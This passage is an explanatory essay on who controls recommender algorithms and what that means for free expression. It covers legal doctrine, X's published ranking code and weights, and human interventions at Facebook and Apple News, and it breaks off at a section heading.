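# Who controls the algorithms that select news, music and lessons, and what this means for freedom of expression

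## What algorithmic curation is and what freedom of expression protects

Algorithmic curation is the use of software to select and order content for people. Facebook and Google News curate posts and articles this way, Spotify curates songs, and adaptive learning software curates schoolwork, choosing each student's next task based on earlier answers. The software that makes these choices is called a recommender system. It predicts what a user will respond to and picks content accordingly. On a social network, its output is a feed, the list of items the user sees. Search engines and online shops also use recommender systems. *Recommender systems, platform power and the case Google LLC and others* (Muraca, 2026) treats them all as instruments of power because they determine what a person sees and in what order.

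Curating content differs from removing it. When YouTube's recommender stops suggesting a video, few people will come across it, but anyone with the link can still play it. Showing content less often without removing it is called demotion, and users who suspect it has happened to them without notice call it shadowbanning. If demotion leaves a post with no audience, the effect is almost the same as removal. *Bye, Bye, Appleby?* (De Naeyer, 2025) mentions a Belgian and a Dutch case in which users won compensation because a platform had cut their reach without a clear explanation. De Naeyer expects courts to find such measures harder to judge than plain removals.

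Curating also differs from creating, but AI assistants (chatbots built on language models, which often search the web before they answer) do both. They pick a few sources and then write the text that the user reads instead of those sources.

### The editor and the feed

People usually explain curation by comparing it with the work of a newspaper editor. The editor's name is in the paper, and a court can hold the editor or the publisher liable for what it prints. All readers of an edition get the same front page, so a politician or a subscriber can point to it when they complain. With a personalised feed, two neighbours who open the same app at the same minute see different lists, and neither knows what the other got.

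In 2016 Facebook took down a famous photograph from the Vietnam War, and the editor-in-chief of the Norwegian daily *Aftenposten* called Mark Zuckerberg the world's most powerful editor. Natali Helberger, a professor of information law at the University of Amsterdam, asked on a London School of Economics blog what kind of editor that would be. Facebook had no editorial mission, and its business depended on clicks. Yet it controlled how people found news, whom they shared it with and how they could react to it, which no newspaper had ever done. She called it a "social editor" and doubted that the company should have an editor's legal status and freedoms.

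Caplan and boyd (2016), in *Who Controls the Public Sphere in an Era of Algorithms?*, describe a common worry that algorithms do an editor's work but nobody treats them as editors. This comparison makes newspapers look a little better than they were. Readers never saw the stories that an editor rejected, and Caplan and boyd note that the national press and broadcasters of the twentieth century offered a narrow set of issues and perspectives that left out the concerns of many minorities.

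### Who makes the decisions

In computer science an algorithm is a step-by-step set of operations, which sounds neutral. Caplan and boyd object that engineers and other employees make countless decisions in designing one. The decisions behind a feed fall to different people, roughly in this order:

1. Those who supply the data. Mostly these are users, through what they click, follow or skip. Their habits come along with the data. Caplan and boyd cite a study by Latanya Sweeney of Harvard, who found that Google searches for names associated with Black people brought up advertisements for arrest records much more often than searches for names associated with white people. She traced this to advertising software that learned from users' reactions. Some people also supply false data on purpose, for instance by running bots that make a topic look popular.
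2. Those who choose the goal. Someone at the company decides what the software should pursue. It may be engagement, meaning measurable reactions such as likes, replies, shares and viewing time, or it may be sales, or a student's progress.
3. Those who set the weights. A weight is a number that says how much one predicted reaction counts in a ranking score. If a reply counts for more than a like, posts that start arguments will tend to rise.
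4. Those who write the exceptions. An override is a human decision that raises or lowers particular content regardless of its ordinary score.
5. The owners, who hire the people in the three previous places and can reverse what they did.
6. Governments, which regulate the company and can also lean on it informally. By 2016, as Caplan and boyd report, US officials were already discussing with Silicon Valley companies whether algorithms could change the conversation about the Islamic State on social media.

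In a small firm, one person may hold several of these positions. The whole chain produces editorial power, the ability to decide what an audience is likely to see and in what order.

Outsiders may not know who exercises this power, because no masthead lists the engineer who changed a weight in the algorithm or the manager who asked for the change.

People may know which company selected an item and still not know the criteria. Franck and Peitz observe in *Recommendation Power* (2026) that users and sellers often cannot tell whether an item is prominent because it is relevant, because somebody paid, or because the platform favours its own product. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets duties for online platforms, requires the largest ones to document their ranking criteria. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), early audits (structured tests by people who did not build the system) found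 significant gaps between the documents and what outside researchers could observe.

Or they may not know the effect, and publishing the criteria would not reveal it. Companies revise their algorithms often, and what a person sees depends on that person's data as much as on the code, so Caplan and boyd think that studying an algorithm out of context explains little about anyone's feed. Finding an effect requires a comparison, so researchers speak of amplification only relative to a stated baseline. Content is amplified if it appears more often than it would in, for example, a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

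During the US midterm elections of 2010, Facebook gave some users a way to tell their friends that they had voted and withheld it from a control group. It found that the message raised turnout by a fraction of one per cent. Caplan and boyd put the potential total at 400,000 voters. The experiment tested a message and a button, not a change in ranking, but it shows how an effect can be large in total yet invisible to each participant. If a company gave such a nudge mainly to one party's supporters, those supporters would have no way of noticing. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain named that possibility "digital gerrymandering".

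### A right to speak and a right to receive

Freedom of expression protects both speakers and listeners. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966, gives everyone the right to hold opinions without interference and the freedom to "seek, receive and impart" information and ideas of all kinds (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Freedom of information, opinion and expression*, 2013). Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights also protects receiving and imparting information and ideas, but it lacks the word "seek" (Media Defence, *The European Court of Human Rights and Access to Information*).

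The listener's right to receive information is narrow. In *Leander v. Sweden*, the European Court of Human Rights held that it basically prohibits a government from restricting people's access to information that others wish, or may be willing, to give them. If a blogger wants to publish and a reader wants to read, the state needs a good reason to stop them, but the rule does not require a company to put the blog in the reader's feed.

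Muraca argues that a recommender system affects the right to receive information under Article 10 when it shows a person one political orientation or a small range of views. He concludes that the right should include access to a pluralistic, unbiased and diverse information environment. This is a proposal about what the article ought to mean, and it goes well beyond *Leander*. "Unbiased" is hard to apply to a ranking, because any order puts something first. Pluralism is easier to apply, since one can at least count sources and viewpoints.

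American law distinguishes more sharply between government and private companies. The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech, and courts apply the same ban to government at every level, but not to private companies. A user whose posts are ranked low on X therefore has no First Amendment claim against X, but X can invoke the amendment against a government that tries to dictate its ranking. US courts have begun to rule on this question.

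The European Convention on Human Rights can require a state to protect people's rights against private parties, but this duty is limited. In the leading case, *Appleby v. UK* (2003), the owner of a shopping centre had kept campaigners out, and the Court held that freedom of expression does not guarantee access to a particular forum. Free expression overrides the owner's property rights only if the restriction prevents "any effective exercise" of it or destroys the essence of the right. Someone whom a platform has demoted can still post there and elsewhere, so most complaints about ranking would probably fail this test.

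That test may not last. In July 2025 the same court ruled for Google against Russia, which had fined the company enormous sums, partly for keeping videos critical of the government on YouTube. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the Court stated that internet intermediaries that play a curatorial or editorial role, including through algorithms, have duties of care and due diligence, which may grow with the reach of what they carry. Judge Pavli agreed with the result but went further in a separate opinion. As De Naeyer reports it, he wrote that large platforms, unlike shopping centres, are in the information business, and that whether a person has a real alternative is now a much more complicated question. He left open whether everyone must have access to these platforms, but thought people should at least get notice, reasons and an appeal when a platform removes their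 content or suspends their account. The majority did not take this up, and his opinion is not binding.

Even on Pavli's view, no one would have a general right to an audience. It is hard to see how anyone could, because a feed has only one top place, and a right to it would be a claim against everyone else who posted that day.

Still, the order matters a great deal because users' attention is limited. Budzinski and Karg (2022), in *Algorithmic Search and Recommender Systems in the Digital Services Act*, cite studies confirming that most users notice only the first four or five search results or recommendations, and in effect choose among those. If a service has 500 new posts for someone who takes in five, the ranking determines which 495 that person misses, even though all of them remain lawfully published and available. The top items would have earned some of their attention anyway, because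 a decent ranking puts relevant items first, so the figure does not measure the effect of position alone. It does explain why people who are free to speak still compete for a high ranking.

### Opinion power and recommendation power

Neither treaty has a term for this sort of control. *The Political Power of Platforms* (Helberger, 2020) uses *Meinungsmacht*, or opinion power, a term the German Federal Constitutional Court coined for the media's ability to influence how individuals and the public form opinions. The Court was concerned that if one broadcaster or publisher gained a dominant share of this power, pluralism and eventually democracy would suffer. Media law has therefore long tried to spread opinion power among many owners, whether or not any of them has abused it.

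Helberger argues that platforms hold opinion power although they mostly carry other people's speech. This power comes from data about users and tools for directing attention. Platforms sell it to advertisers and political parties, and sometimes use it themselves, as when Google rallied its users against a copyright bill, or Uber and Airbnb mobilised their customers against new regulations. Helberger also describes "systemic opinion power", the power to make other players in a democracy dependent on them. Newspapers need platforms to reach readers, parties need them to reach voters, and a press that depends on a company is badly placed to investigate it.

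European governments were then drafting laws to make platforms answer for harmful content, but Helberger thought such duties would confirm platforms as governors of online speech and so strengthen them. She wanted rival powers and diffused control over algorithms instead. She concedes that measurement is a weakness of her approach. Regulators can count a newspaper's readers, but there is no agreed way to measure how much opinion power a ranking carries, and the concept describes a capacity, not a demonstrated effect on anyone's views. *Dealing with Opinion Power in the Platform World* continues this line of work and finds that current media concentration law does not apply to platforms.

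Franck and Peitz, a lawyer and an economist at the University of Mannheim, approach the subject through markets and start from two existing concepts. Information power is the control a company gains by selecting and ranking the options people see. Intermediation power comes from standing between two groups, especially when businesses depend on the platform to reach customers. Recommendation power combines the two, because a platform that steers users' choices also distributes the visibility that businesses need.

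They then ask what a platform might want to do with it. Their benchmark is independent advice, roughly what an adviser with no stake in the matter would recommend. They compare this with fifteen other goals, in three groups.

| Group | Goals a platform may pursue |
|---|---|
| Immediate value | Earning from other firms' transactions; earning from its own offers; extracting more value from users; sponsored recommendations; creating advertising space; learning users' preferences |
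| Future value | Engagement and retention; shaping perceptions; steering demand for operational reasons; dependence on the company's ecosystem; preserving its position as a gateway |
| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuasion on behalf of third parties; ideological and social influence; welfare and the public interest; integrity and safety of the platform |

Amazon's recommenders favour the company's own-brand products over comparable ones from other sellers, according to audit research that *Agentic AI* cites. This is an example of a service earning from its own offers. Other departures from the benchmark are harmless or even welcome, such as holding back a fraudulent post for safety. One design can serve several goals, which makes it hard to tell why a service chose it. If a music service plays more songs from one record label, the reason may be that listeners like them, that the label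 accepted a lower payment, or both. Franck and Peitz call this an inferential gap between the design and the objective behind it.

Recommendation power and opinion power differ in scope. When a song drops out of a playlist, the musician loses income but public opinion doesn't change much, so the concept of recommendation power fits and that of opinion power hardly does. Both concepts apply to news. Neither fits lessons very well, because a student usually has not chosen the software and cannot leave it for a competitor. The school chose it, and the program controls what the student sees next more through the school's authority than through any market position.

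## How a feed ranks posts and who sets the weights

X, formerly Twitter, has published more of its ranking code than any other big social network. The code is for its "For You" feed, which mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from strangers. Twitter released a first version in March 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. X released a rewritten system on 20 January 2026 and a major update on 15 May, then added the weights on 13 August. More updates have followed, the latest in early December. Readers can use these releases to trace a post through the feed, at least as X describes the process.

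### From a few thousand candidates to 35 posts

Suppose a teacher posts a photograph of a flooded street. An hour later a man in the same town, who doesn't follow her, opens X. A program called Home Mixer builds his feed on the spot. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the guide to the May release, lists the steps. (xAI is Musk's AI company.)

Home Mixer first gathers candidate posts. A store named Thunder supplies recent posts from the accounts the man follows. The teacher's post isn't among them, so it has to be found by searching the whole network, which is mainly done by a machine-learning system called Phoenix. Phoenix represents the man as a long list of numbers, based on his past activity, and each post as another list. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and passes on the posts with the highest totals. If he has recently liked posts about the local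 river, the flood picture has a good chance of being passed on.

Filters then remove duplicates, the man's own posts, posts he has already seen, posts from accounts he has blocked or muted, posts with words he has muted, and anything too old. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian report on the August release, gives the age limit as 48 hours. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the same code, calls that too broad because the limit depends on how a post came in. A post that fails any filter gets no score, however popular it is.

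Phoenix then ranks the remaining posts. Its ranking part is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, which xAI adapted from its language model Grok-1. For each post, it estimates how likely the user is to react in various ways. The May guide lists fifteen reactions, including liking, replying, reposting, following the author and lingering over the post. Four are hostile: marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. By August, the number of predictions had grown to about sixty, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

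Phoenix handles each post separately, so the flood picture gets the same predictions whether the other posts are football results or war news. This also lets X keep up to 750 scored posts for three minutes and reuse them, so someone who refreshes within that time may see much the same feed again.

### The score

Home Mixer turns the predictions into a single number:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each reaction)

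Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reported that in 2023 Twitter gave a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 13.5. If a user was equally likely to like a post or reply to it, the possible reply added 27 times as much to the post's score as the possible like.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with the 2023 weights | Score with both weights at 1 |
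|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.050 + 0.027 = 0.077 | 0.102 |
| Post B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.015 + 0.270 = 0.285 | 0.050 |

Post A might be a pretty landscape and post B a provocative remark about parking. With the 2023 weights, B scores much higher than A. With equal weights, A scores twice as high as B, although the posts and the user's tastes are the same. B overtakes A when a reply counts more than about 3.9 times as much as a like, and in 2023 it counted 27 times as much.

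The August 2026 release narrowed that gap. Antipov lists these weights, among others:

| Predicted reaction | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Clicking a link to another site | 0.2 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
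| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

A reply now counted ten times as much as a like, so B would still beat A, by 0.115 to 0.060. A 10 per cent chance that a user will click through to a newspaper article adds 0.02 to a post's score, while a 10 per cent chance that the user will reply to the post adds 0.5. A publisher whose readers click through without replying therefore gets much less from this formula than one whose readers argue in the replies.

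As soon as the negative weights appeared, people on X concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, because a report has a weight of -234 and a like has a weight of 0.5. The next day X's engineers added a note to the code explaining that the weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. Antipov writes that the predicted chance of a report is, on average, more than a thousand times smaller than that of a like. If post B has a like probability of 0.03 and a report probability a thousand times lower, the like adds 0.015 to its score and the report subtracts 0.007. But if the model predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance that a certain user will report B, the penalty is 0.234, and B's score for that user drops below zero.

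The 2023 system also used predictions. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an online explainer, describes a model that forecast 15 kinds of engagement and multiplied each forecast by its weight. A researcher was therefore wrong, or at least oversimplifying, when he told Engadget that the old version added up actual likes and shares (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026).

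X suggests in its code comments that if a hostile group tried to bury a post by reporting it in bulk, the reports would mostly affect recommendations to people who behave like the group's members. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions, however, that coordinated reports might still influence the model's training or the separate moderation systems, neither of which the formula describes.

### Adjustments after the sum

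Home Mixer lowers the raw scores of an author's additional posts so that one busy account can't fill the feed. The author's highest-scoring post keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5 per cent, the one after that 43.75 per cent, and so on towards a floor of 25 per cent. These figures fit the multiplier 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ, where n is the number of that author's posts ranked higher.

Posts from strangers lose another quarter of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. In the example, suppose that B comes from a stranger who already has one post higher up. Its August score of 0.115 falls to 0.115 × 0.625 × 0.75, or about 0.054. If A is an original post from an account the user follows, it keeps its score of 0.060 and moves ahead of B.

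Other rules favour little-known posts and authors. The August code can lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. Another step separates similar posts in the list, which lowers the total score somewhat.

Home Mixer then picks 50 posts, and a separate system checks whether each may appear, using labels for spam, malicious links, hate, gore and much else. It applies 26 more checks to posts from strangers than to posts from accounts the user follows. These include spam detectors that X has tuned to catch as much as possible, so they also catch innocent posts. If one of them wrongly flags the teacher's flood picture, her followers will still see it but the man in her town will not. She would notice only that new viewers had stopped coming. Many complaints about shadowbanning may begin this way. *X shares new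 insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in August X started testing a tool that shows people such labels on their own accounts and posts.

About 35 posts reach the screen. The advertising software may still reorder them so that advertisements appear only beside content it classes as safe for brands.

### Who decides when there are no hand-made features

A feature is a piece of information that engineers prepare for a ranking model, such as how often a user has replied to an author in the past month. According to *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, a newsletter's comparison of the releases, the 2023 system had hundreds of features that different teams built over a decade. In its guide to the May release, xAI says it has removed all of them. Phoenix receives the record of what a user liked, answered and shared, and learns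 which patterns matter.

People have stepped back from only one part of the ranking, although the announcement suggests a broader change. Engineers no longer decide that a user's past replies to an author should influence the prediction. People still decide which reactions to predict and how much weight each gets, and they wrote the rules that lower the scores of posts by repeated authors and strangers. The training data also matters more than before. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University told Engadget that a model trained on biased data may stay biased whatever else its designers take into account. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, added that more and more of the decisions now happen inside neural networks that even X's engineers don't fully understand.

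This makes the weights the easiest place for the company to exercise control. They are plain numbers in a configuration file, and X changes them often. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by a user who goes through every release with the help of an AI model, lists the values for "not interested" since the summer:

| When | Weight of "not interested" |
|---|---|
| August 2026 | −43.2 |
| Late September | −47.52 |
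| Mid-October | −52.272 |
| Early November | −53.07 |
| Early December | −55.72 |

The first two increases are exactly 10 per cent each, which suggests that someone was raising the weight in fixed steps. But a weight's raw value can mislead, because multiplying every weight by the same amount would leave the order of posts unchanged. The weight of a like also rose between August and December, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty for "not interested" fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to about 79.

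One change adds 15 to the reply weight of 5 for original posts when the author and the reader follow each other. If post B came from a mutual follower, its August score would rise from 0.115 to 0.415. A mutual follower's post gains very little if the model predicts that the reader is unlikely to reply. The change favours conversation between acquaintances. That is a defensible view of what the network is for, but a small staff made this choice about what millions of people read.

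X has also changed which reactions it counts. Commenting on the 2023 code, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University noted with approval that Twitter did not seem to predict whether a user would pause over a post. People can't help staring at some things they would never share, and a system that rewards staring will show them more of these. The 2026 system does predict viewing time. In the August code, each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004, so 125 seconds equal one like predicted with certainty. In October, Musk announced new models that would better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading, though IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) called the effect on feeds uncertain. Finishing a long article is probably a better sign of interest than pausing over a car crash, so how well the new models distinguish the two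 will matter a good deal to news publishers.

Users have some influence over their feeds. The Knight Institute pointed out that negative feedback also had a high weight in 2023, so users could improve their feeds by spending a little time marking posts as unwanted. Doing this changes the predictions for that user but not the weights X set.

### The feedback loop

Phoenix learns from what users do, which depends on what Phoenix has shown them. A user who enjoys gardening but can't resist a political quarrel might read the gardening posts in silence and reply to the quarrels. The model then predicts that she will reply to quarrels, the reply weight raises their rank, and her next feed has more of them. She replies to some of those too. After a few weeks, the record contains hundreds of her reactions to politics and hardly any to gardening, partly because she has seen so few gardening posts.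 A model trained on that record will rate politics as her main interest.

The model has no record of how a user would have reacted to posts she never saw. It can guess from the reactions of similar users, but the same system also selected the posts they saw. This loop undermines the defence that people respond well to what the feed offers, because they can't respond to posts it doesn't show them. A Stanford-led study from August 2026 found that X's algorithm wrongly treats outrage as interest, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

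Some of X's safeguards against manipulation strengthen the feedback loop. Antipov reports that a hostile reaction counts in ranking only if the post reached the user through the home feed. This prevents a group from sharing a link in a chat and pushing the post down by reporting it together, but it also means that the system learns what people dislike only from posts it picked for them. The boost for little-known authors weakens the loop, because it gives a place in the feed to a post on which the model has little data, and users' reactions provide more. However, the boost covers only one place in 35.

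People who write posts are part of a slower feedback loop. X gave replies a heavy weight in its ranking, and once people knew this, they wrote posts to provoke replies. Those posts then became part of the training data. Mick found that X has begun labelling posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. An AI model identifies these posts, and according to X's own description of the label, predicted replies to them no longer count towards their score.

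### What the published code leaves out

Each release of 2026 disclosed more than the one before, and each had gaps.

| Release | What X added | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | The steps of the pipeline and the names of the reactions | The values of all weights; the code that rescales scores; the training data; the trained model |
| 15 May | A small trained model that outsiders can run; code for classifying posts and placing advertisements | The values of the weights; the training data; the full-size model |
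| 13 August | The weights; the visibility filters; code for training and running Phoenix | The live model's learned numbers; users' data and the code that assembles their histories; the instructions given to the AI that labels posts; some rule files and several cut-offs; the advertising auction |
| Early December | New weights and labels | At least one switch in the ranking code |

X said in January that it was leaving out the weights "for security reasons", Engadget reported. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz who simulates social networks, found the release useless for reproducing the feed because the trained model was missing. In August X partly addressed this complaint by publishing the weights and supplying artificial data on which researchers can train their own Phoenix. They still can't train it on what X's users did, so its predictions will differ from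 those of X's model, and the public lacks the probabilities used in the formula.

The missing cut-offs matter especially for speech. A filter for abusive posts needs a cut-off, the degree of certainty above which it acts. In several places, the August code has 9.99 instead of the real figure. Readers can see that X restricts a certain kind of post, but they can't tell whether it restricts one in a thousand or one in ten.

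Even a complete release would not prove what runs on X's servers, because a company can publish one version and run another. Nobody has shown that X does so, and Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, saw no sign that the 2023 code was fake, though he called it highly redacted and incomplete. A more ordinary problem is that the published code can produce many different feeds. Some settings vary between experimental groups of users, and an alternative scoring method is included but switched off. Mick could find every part of the reply-bait label's mechanism except the last switch, so he could only guess that X had turned it on.

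Published code also goes out of date. When Twitter first released its code, Musk promised to keep it current. X seems to have done little to keep that promise apart from the revision of the weights that Landian News described, and Social Media Today concluded in January 2026 that X had never updated the code. That month Musk promised a new release every four weeks, as PPC Land (2026) reported, but the next major one took almost four months. X has released updates much more often since August.

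In July 2026 Musk said X would publish its entire codebase "with no exceptions" after a security review, and The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026) reported that X would invite outsiders to check that the public code matches what its servers run. The August release covered only the feed. To check the match, someone independent would need access to the production system to compare its software and settings with the public copy, and to rerun a sample of real requests to see whether the same posts come out. They would also have to repeat the check, since the weights can change within a week. The European Commission, which has opened an inquiry into X's recommender system, can demand internal material that isn't in the public repository.

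The same check could help settle suspicions of political bias. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, notes that critics accuse Musk of increasing the reach of his own account and of accounts with similar views, and that conservatives suspected Twitter's earlier management of holding them back. The institute doubts that publishing part of the code will bring clarity. A special boost for one account could be stored in a setting or data file outside the repository, so its absence from the public code is weak evidence that there is no boost.

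Meta and TikTok disclose less than X, which Engadget found in early 2026 was the only major social network to have opened any of its recommendation code. Meta has described its method only in general terms. An engineering article by Facebook (2021) describes a function that combines characteristics of a post, such as its type and whether the viewer and the author are family, into a predicted reaction. In its example, a man named Juan often interacts with his friend Saanvi and has engaged more with videos than with photos, so her new video ranks above another friend's photo. Outsiders have no released code to show them how heavily Facebook weights a comment compared with a like, or how heavily TikTok weights a second of viewing.

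## How owners and staff step in to raise or lower content

Every large service intervenes in its own ranking, often out of necessity. Spammers and swindlers tailor their posts to the ranking formula, so someone must hold those posts back. A flood warning posted two minutes ago has no likes yet, so a service may have to raise it by hand to make sure people see it. Newspaper editors, too, have always decided which story leads. Overriding the ranking is therefore not scandalous in itself, and the disputes of the past decade have mostly been about who made the decision and whether users could have known about it.

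### Editors behind an algorithm

In 2014 Facebook launched Trending Topics, a short list beside the feed that appeared to show which news subjects people were talking about. In 2016 a member of the team that ran it told the technology site Gizmodo that editors regularly removed conservative news sites by hand, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook kills its Trending Topics feature* (2018). Tom Stocky, a Facebook vice-president, answered that "we do not insert stories artificially into trending topics". The *Guardian* then published the team's manual. The Next Web's *Leaked Facebook manual shows editors have near-total control over trending topics* (2016) reported that the manual gave editors the final say and let them add topics by hand, provided these were already in their review tools.

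Facebook then gave its own account of how it chose trending topics. According to *Information About Trending Topics* (Osofsky, 2016), an algorithm proposed topics whose mentions had jumped, and a program that scanned news sites added breaking events. Reviewers threw out about 40 per cent of the proposals as noise, such as "DVD" or "#weekend". They wrote a description of each remaining topic, and reports from at least three of more than a thousand listed outlets had to support the description. Reviewers could also raise a topic's importance if most of ten major outlets were covering the event. Staff had called removing a topic "blacklisting" and replacing one "injecting". Facebook renamed these "revisit" and "topic correction".

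John Thune, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded that Facebook explain the alleged bias in its Trending Topics section. After a two-week internal investigation, Facebook's general counsel replied that reviewers had approved conservative and liberal topics at "virtually identical rates", but that the company couldn't rule out isolated improper actions (Stretch, 2016, *Response to Chairman John Thune's letter on Trending Topics*). The figures were Facebook's own, and an approval rate covers only the topics that reached a reviewer. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About "Trending Topics" Bias Allegations* mentions another possible source of bias, company guidance that before July 2015 had delayed or kept out topics that major news organisations weren't covering. That guidance could have put stories that began on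 small conservative sites at a disadvantage even if every reviewer was fair.

Facebook dropped the lists of outlets and, in August 2016, stopped having people pick the topics for its Trending Topics list. Three days later, Trending Topics promoted a false story that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly for secretly supporting Hillary Clinton. The story stayed up for hours and Facebook apologised, The Washington Times (2016) reported. The company closed Trending Topics in June 2018, saying it brought only about 1.5 per cent of clicks on news.

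Apple was open about using editors to choose stories for Apple News, which had more than 85 million monthly users in early 2019. The app showed five Top Stories, which staff selected from 100 to 200 pitches a day, and below them Trending Stories, which an algorithm picked. *Auditing News Curation Systems* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2019) compared the two.

The researchers first had to find out whether all users saw the same Trending Stories. They paid people across the United States to photograph the list at agreed times, which gave them 83 usable screenshots. Nine showed a headline that was missing from a control phone, but each of those headlines had been on the control phone's list until its last update. The researchers also set a simulated phone's location to each of the 50 state capitals, and it got the same stories as one at Apple's headquarters. One phone could therefore represent all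 users, and they recorded both lists for 62 days in spring 2019.

| | Top Stories (editors) | Trending Stories (algorithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories recorded | 1,268 | 3,144 |
| Average time on display | 7.2 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Share of the most common source | 9.8% | 16.1% |
| Share of the three most common sources | 23.7% | 45.2% |
| Share of the ten most common sources | 55.7% | 74.8% |

The Trending algorithm favoured celebrities, while the Top Stories editors favoured health care, immigration and foreign affairs. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing member of Congress, was named in a dozen Trending headlines and in no Top Stories headline. The editors may have been exercising sober news judgement or keeping a popular politician off the front page, and a count of headlines can't show which. Human editors don't guarantee variety either. In an earlier study of the British Top Stories,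 cited by Bandy and Diakopoulos, six publishers supplied three quarters of 1,031 articles. Everyone gets the same Top Stories list, as with a newspaper's front page, and officials have since complained about it.

### Changing the formula for everyone

Staff can also raise or lower content by changing how all posts are ranked, without acting on any particular story. In January 2018 Facebook announced a new ranking. *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing* (Mosseri, 2018) describes it as "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation". The new score, called "meaningful social interactions", gave comments, shares and emoji reactions more weight than likes.

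Facebook made the aim of its 2018 algorithm changes public from the start, but what staff learned about the effects came out in September 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* published internal memos. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, described an email that Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, sent to Facebook in late 2018. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while the company's news videos and articles about animals did poorly. Facebook's own researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage, according to Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021). Facebook replied that partisan divisions were older than the company and that meaningful engagement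 with friends and family was better for people's well-being (Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*). Even if both points are true, they do not answer Peretti's complaint, which was about what publishers now had a reason to produce.

Facebook's weighting of emoji reactions came to light in the same way a month later. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the *Washington Post* article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that, starting in 2017, Facebook had counted each emoji reaction as five likes. The company reasoned that someone who picks an emoji has been moved more than someone who taps "like". According to Nieman Lab (2021), one employee questioned the fivefold weight at the time, and staff on teams that dealt with harmful content raised concerns about amplifying anger.

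The headline singled out anger, but "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad" had the same weight. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" affected the ranking of far more posts. That correction is fair, but the weight given to anger was still a problem because angry reactions collect on particular posts. In 2018 Facebook's researchers found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news, and the company later cut the emoji's weight to zero, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. The same leaked documents showed that live video could count up to 600 times as much as other posts. Facebook capped the multiplier at 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, one of several emergency changes it made around the 2020 election.

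### Turning politics down and up again

In *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021), Meta kept a public, running log of its next big intervention. In February 2021 Facebook began showing less political content to a small percentage of users in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, then in the United States. According to the log, people had said they didn't want politics to take over their feeds. By August the tests put less weight on the chance that a user would comment on or share a political post, and more on the chance of negative feedback. Facebook applied the lower weights worldwide in July 2022.

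The first tests exempted posts from official government agencies, so a ministry's announcement could keep its reach while a campaign group's criticism of it lost some. The log also included a warning that publishers might lose traffic, and some did. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *華爾街日報揭露 臉書一度採取激進手段「靜音」政治和健康類內容*, a Chinese-language summary of another *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that Courier Newsroom, an American publisher, posted 14.5 per cent more in October 2022 but its reach on Facebook fell by 42.5 per cent. *Mother Jones*, a magazine that covers politics and social issues, reached 35 per cent fewer people in 2022 than in 2021. These are the publishers' own figures, and other changes at Facebook may account for part of the loss. Some newsrooms turned to lurid crime stories instead, which are very unlikely to be what users were asking for.

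Mark Zuckerberg himself reversed Meta's policy of limiting political content in January 2025. "We're bringing back civic content," he said in a video quoted in *How Meta's content moderation changes will put more politics in your feed* (Combs, 2025). The change covered Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The researcher DiResta recalls in *If You Give a Mouse a Cookie* that supporters of Kamala Harris had complained that political accounts were largely hidden on these platforms. Users can change how much political content they see, but Meta chooses the default. In September 2024 Facebook users had to change the setting to see more politics, and by May 2025 they had to change it to see less. Most people probably never open that menu, so the default matters more than the option to change it.

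### Lifting one video or one person

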